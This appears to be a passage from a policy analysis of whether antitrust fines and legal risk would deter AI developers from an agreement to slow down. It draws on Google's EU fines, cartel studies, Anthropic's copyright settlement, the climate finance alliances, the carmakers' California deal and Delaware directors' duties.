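A 3.6% fall in the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $54 billion, more than eleven times the Android fine. But a fall that large is unlikely in a slowdown case if the agreement had brought the developers little profit, because investors would lose little when it ended. They might even welcome the news if they thought the company could now release its models sooner.

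Furlong (2025), in *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump*, recalled that Facebook's shares rose after news of its $5 billion privacy fine in July 2019, because investors considered the penalty manageable. The rise is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because Facebook had told investors three months earlier to expect a fine of $3–5 billion, so much of the cost was already in the share price. In July, investors mainly learned that the penalty would be no worse than expected.

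### Whether cartels pay

In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), Connor and Lande asked whether all American sanctions combined were large enough to deter cartels. They added up fines, private settlements and prison sentences, converting prison time into money, and compared the total with what cartels had gained. To account for cartels that escape, they assumed that the authorities caught roughly a quarter of them.

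Connor and Lande estimated that cartel sanctions were only 9% to 21% as large as they needed to be to deter the average cartel. They concluded that price-fixing is usually profitable.

This is hard to reconcile with the British surveys unless deterrence works on only some cartels. Connor and Lande could study only cartels that companies had formed, not those that lawyers had talked companies out of. The companies that went ahead presumably expected larger profits or thought they were unlikely to get caught.

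The result also depends on how profitable price-fixing is. A cartel that raises prices by 20% for several years can pay a substantial fine and still profit, but the same fine would exceed the gains of a developer that expects to benefit very little from slowing down. Sanctions far too weak to deter the average cartel could therefore still deter a slowdown agreement.

### What Google changed after its European fines

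After the Shopping decision in 2017, Google let rival price-comparison services bid for places in the shopping box at the top of its European search results. It ran its own comparison service as a separate unit that had to bid against them. Rivals complained that they now had to pay for traffic and that the box still drew users away from their own sites.

After the Android decision in 2018, Google stopped requiring European phone makers that wanted its app store to install its search engine and browser too. It began to charge for the apps instead, reportedly up to $40 a phone, and offered the search engine and browser under a separate licence. It later gave users a screen for choosing a search engine. Rivals at first had to bid for a place on it, but from 2021 Google listed them for free.

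Google changed the practices the Commission objected to, but its share of mobile searches in Europe stayed above 90%. In the AdTech case, Google proposed changes to its advertising products in November 2025 but refused to sell any part of the business.

The Commission's orders probably did more than its fines to cause these changes. Google would have owed daily penalties if it had ignored the orders, but changing its conduct could not reduce the original fine. In the AdSense case, Google ended the disputed practices in 2016, soon after the Commission sent formal objections and more than two years before the fine.

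The dates of Google's four fines do not really support the claim, sometimes made, that it treats fines as a business expense. Google began all the conduct it was fined for before it received the first fine, in the Shopping case, in 2017. The AdSense conduct began in 2006, the Android conduct in 2011 and the AdTech conduct in 2014. The AdTech case is the strongest evidence for the claim, because the Commission found that Google continued that conduct for years after the earlier fines.

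Google could redesign a search page and still make money from it. AI developers would have less room to redesign a slowdown agreement, because the common pace they want is the part that the law forbids.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

Furlong, an analyst at the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, argued that AI companies can absorb almost any penalty, citing Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. In September 2025, the same week the parties proposed the settlement, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so the settlement came to about 0.8% of its valuation. Furlong thought companies probably see such sums as "little more than a speed bump" on the way to human-level AI.

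Anthropic's growth made the $1.5 billion settlement even easier to pay. Its sales in the third quarter of 2025 were $1.4 billion, so the settlement was slightly more than three months' revenue. The authors' lawyers asked for final approval at a hearing on 23 April 2026, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). By then Anthropic's sales had more than tripled. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it took in that much every eight days. The settlement also let it pay in instalments over two years.

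A competition fine would probably shrink in the same way relative to the company's sales. If sales grow twelvefold between the offence and the payment, a fine based on sales during the offence will take up a twelfth of the share of sales that it would have taken up then.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic had already downloaded the books when the authors sued, while developers considering a slowdown agreement can still choose whether to break the law. Anthropic's willingness to pay in 2025 therefore doesn't show that it would have downloaded the books if it had known in advance how much it would have to pay.

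Some evidence suggests that legal risk changed Anthropic's behaviour. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, the company downloaded pirated books but also bought printed ones and scanned them. The order recounts that Anthropic had become less keen on training with the pirated copies for legal reasons, although it kept them. It was therefore using a slower, more expensive and lawful alternative before anyone had sued it.

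Furlong also cited a remark by William Alsup, the judge who first handled the case, that the settlement would give Anthropic "a clean bill of health going forward". Furlong took this as a sign that even the courts see that payments fail to change incentives. But Alsup meant that Anthropic would no longer risk another lawsuit over the same thing, which is the purpose of a settlement. A developer that paid a competition fine and carried on with the slowdown would not get that protection.

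### The climate alliances

Between 2020 and 2021, hundreds of banks, insurers and asset managers joined alliances whose members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions they financed or insured to net zero by 2050. Like a slowdown agreement, the alliances asked competitors to give up some business for the public good. Republican state attorneys general in the United States argued that the commitments could amount to an unlawful boycott of fossil-fuel companies.

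| Alliance | Pressure from American states | Main departures | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | Letter from 23 attorneys general, May 2023 | Munich Re, March 2023; many others in May and June | Closed, April 2024 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Demands for documents from 19 attorneys general, October 2022 | The six largest US banks, December 2024 to January 2025 | Closed, October 2025 |
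| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | Lawsuit by 11 states against three managers, November 2024 | Vanguard, December 2022; BlackRock, January 2025 | Suspended its work, January 2025 |

No authority had fined any of these companies over the alliances when they left. The insurers provide the clearest evidence that antitrust risk alone can matter. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, left before the attorneys general sent their letter. It said that insurers could do little together without material antitrust risk, and that it would pursue its climate goals on its own. Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and others left within weeks of the letter, and by the summer the alliance had lost more than half of its roughly 30 members.

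The banks' departures fit an antitrust explanation less well. They stayed for more than two years after the attorneys general demanded documents, then left within about five weeks of each other, starting a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election. The legal demands had not changed in the meantime. HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed in the summer of 2025, and by then the alliance had lost so many large members that staying brought them little benefit.

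The asset managers had several reasons to leave the alliance. BlackRock told clients that its membership had "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials". It was also losing business. Florida announced in 2022 that it would withdraw $2 billion from BlackRock, and a Texas schools fund withdrew about $8.5 billion in 2024. Texas had also passed a law in 2021 against placing state money with companies that boycott the energy industry. Even if a company's lawyers were certain that the alliance was legal, it could avoid losing this business only by satisfying the politicians concerned.

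Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024. They alleged that the three had used their shareholdings in coal companies to reduce coal production and so raised electricity prices. Federal antitrust authorities filed a brief supporting much of the states' argument, and in August 2025 a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. Vanguard had left its climate alliance two years before the suit but was still sued over what it had allegedly done as a member.

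Banks also had little to lose by leaving the climate alliances. A bank that quit could keep its own climate targets or quietly drop them, and would lose at most some goodwill. A developer that believed uncontrolled AI might destroy it would give up much more by leaving an agreement to slow down. The alliances therefore show how quickly companies abandon cooperation they value only moderately, but are weaker evidence about companies that think their survival depends on it.

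An agreement among AI developers to slow down could lose members one after another, as the insurers' alliance did. Each departure left the remaining insurers more exposed and with less to gain from taking the risk, which led more of them to leave. AI developers would be more vulnerable to this because there are only a handful of them, so a single departure could end the agreement.

### The carmakers who stayed

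In July 2019, four carmakers agreed with California to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by 3.7% a year. The Justice Department opened an inquiry a month later, but unlike the insurers, none of the carmakers withdrew. In August 2020, six months after the department closed the inquiry, all four signed binding agreements with the state, as did Volvo.

The inquiry may still have discouraged other carmakers from joining. The New York Times reported in August 2019 that Mercedes-Benz was preparing to join, but it never did. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the federal government in the related dispute over California's power to set its own standards. They had commercial reasons for this, so the antitrust threat may have had little influence on their decision.

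The carmakers had a fairly strong legal position, because each reached its agreement with a regulator, and a company can decide for itself to accept a regulator's terms. They also had a business reason to stay in the agreement. California and the states that follow its rules buy a large share of American cars, and the agreement gave the carmakers one predictable standard. Many people also considered the inquiry political. John Elias, an official in the antitrust division, told Congress in 2020 that it had begun the day after Trump criticised the agreement on Twitter.

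The same kind of antitrust threat broke up the insurers' alliance but not the carmakers' agreements. The insurers had promised each other to follow common rules, had doubtful legal protection and gained little from membership. The carmakers had separate agreements with a government and made money from certainty. An AI slowdown organised by a regulator would resemble the carmakers' agreements, while a pact between developers would be closer to the insurers' alliance.

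### Whether a board may simply pay the fine

The idea that a rich company can treat a fine as the price of an agreement has an academic source. In *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982), the law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers have no ethical duty to obey economic regulations just because the regulations exist. They saw the penalty as a measure of how much Congress wants companies to sacrifice to comply, and wrote that managers "should violate the rules when it is profitable to do so".

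Easterbrook and Fischel's argument is narrower than the quotation suggests, because it covers economic regulation, not crimes such as violence, and assumes that penalties are optimal in Landes's sense. If they are, a company that breaks the law and still makes a profit has created more value than it destroyed. But if Connor and Lande were even roughly right, antitrust penalties are far below that level, and we cannot tell from a violation's profitability whether society gained from it.

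Their advice is also illegal under the corporate law of Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are incorporated. Delaware courts usually defer to directors, even when a decision turns out badly, which would protect a board that slowed down on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

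That deference ends when directors knowingly cause the company to break the law. In Metro Communication v. Advanced Mobilecomm (2004), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that those who run a company may not choose to run it illegally, even if they believe that will be profitable. In the Massey Energy case (2011), which concerned a coal company accused of ignoring mine-safety rules, the same court wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Public benefit corporations must also obey the law.

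Directors who knowingly break the law could have to repay the company's fine themselves. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for knowing violations of law, so a shareholder could sue them on the company's behalf to recover the fine. A multibillion-dollar fine would exceed most directors' wealth, and insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate illegality once a court has established it. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, but the move gives its directors little protection here because a Texas charter can't excuse knowing violations either.

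If the company's lawyers advise in good faith that an agreement is probably legal, directors who approve it are not knowingly breaking the law, even if a court later disagrees. Because it is uncertain how courts would treat a safety pause, boards have some freedom to approve one. They would have more freedom to approve separate contracts with an independent auditor than a signed promise to delay products, and almost none once a judge had ordered them to stop.

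Shareholders also rarely win such suits. They normally have to show that the board cannot judge the matter impartially before they may sue on the company's behalf, and they may be reluctant to sue directors whose strategy has made shareholders rich. A slowdown agreement is therefore still possible under the Delaware rule, but the argument about small fines depends on a board openly comparing, say, a $5 billion fine with a $6 billion gain and voting to break the law, which the rule does not allow.

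### What the AI developers did after the September lawsuit

Fear of antitrust law was already affecting the developers before the Buist suit. Felstead noted that in 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination were legal. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggested that they might have avoided unreleased ones for fear of scrutiny, though a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well.

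Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Lehane described the developers' joint work in September as an effort to "prioritize safety". The developers have revealed little about it since. They may have stopped, continued in private or had nothing to announce, and outsiders cannot tell which.

In public, the companies kept calling for a slower pace. In their November proposal for limits on capability, OpenAI's leaders said that never surrendering human control was a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make". Constantin observed that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The omissions could reflect legal caution, since a plaintiff would find it hard to prove an agreement with no terms, but they could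 equally mean that OpenAI had not worked out the details.

The developers also took steps that need no agreement. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost". Around the time of the lawsuit, Anthropic began to publish measurements of its own pace. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company planned to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

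Anthropic added that it would expect the numbers to change "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier". The wording implies that no such coordination existed yet, which would help its defence. In November, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This also suggests that the companies were not coordinating, or at least that Anthropic was not following any agreement they made in September to slow down.

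Amodei meanwhile pressed harder for legislation. In early December, according to a summary of an Axios report in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he called for compulsory audits, a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and perhaps a government power to block training or releases. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the industry would control its own regulator.

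The timing is weak evidence that the subscribers' lawsuit caused this caution, and the developers might have behaved the same way if they had never been sued. Amodei had asked for government help in the essay that prompted the suit, and Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators before the suit was filed. The developers also had reasons to keep racing that were unrelated to antitrust law, including customers, investors and Chinese competitors.

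The latest exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how close they are willing to come to an agreement. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a closely related measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, described this as a measure that laboratories could use "individually", each adopting "common limits" and promising not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures.

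Publishing past results is legally much safer than privately exchanging future release dates, since customers and regulators see the same figures as rivals. Limits that each company adopts individually would also be easier to defend than a contract. But if Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the same limit soon after discussing it in public, a court could still ask whether they had decided separately, even if both companies said they had.
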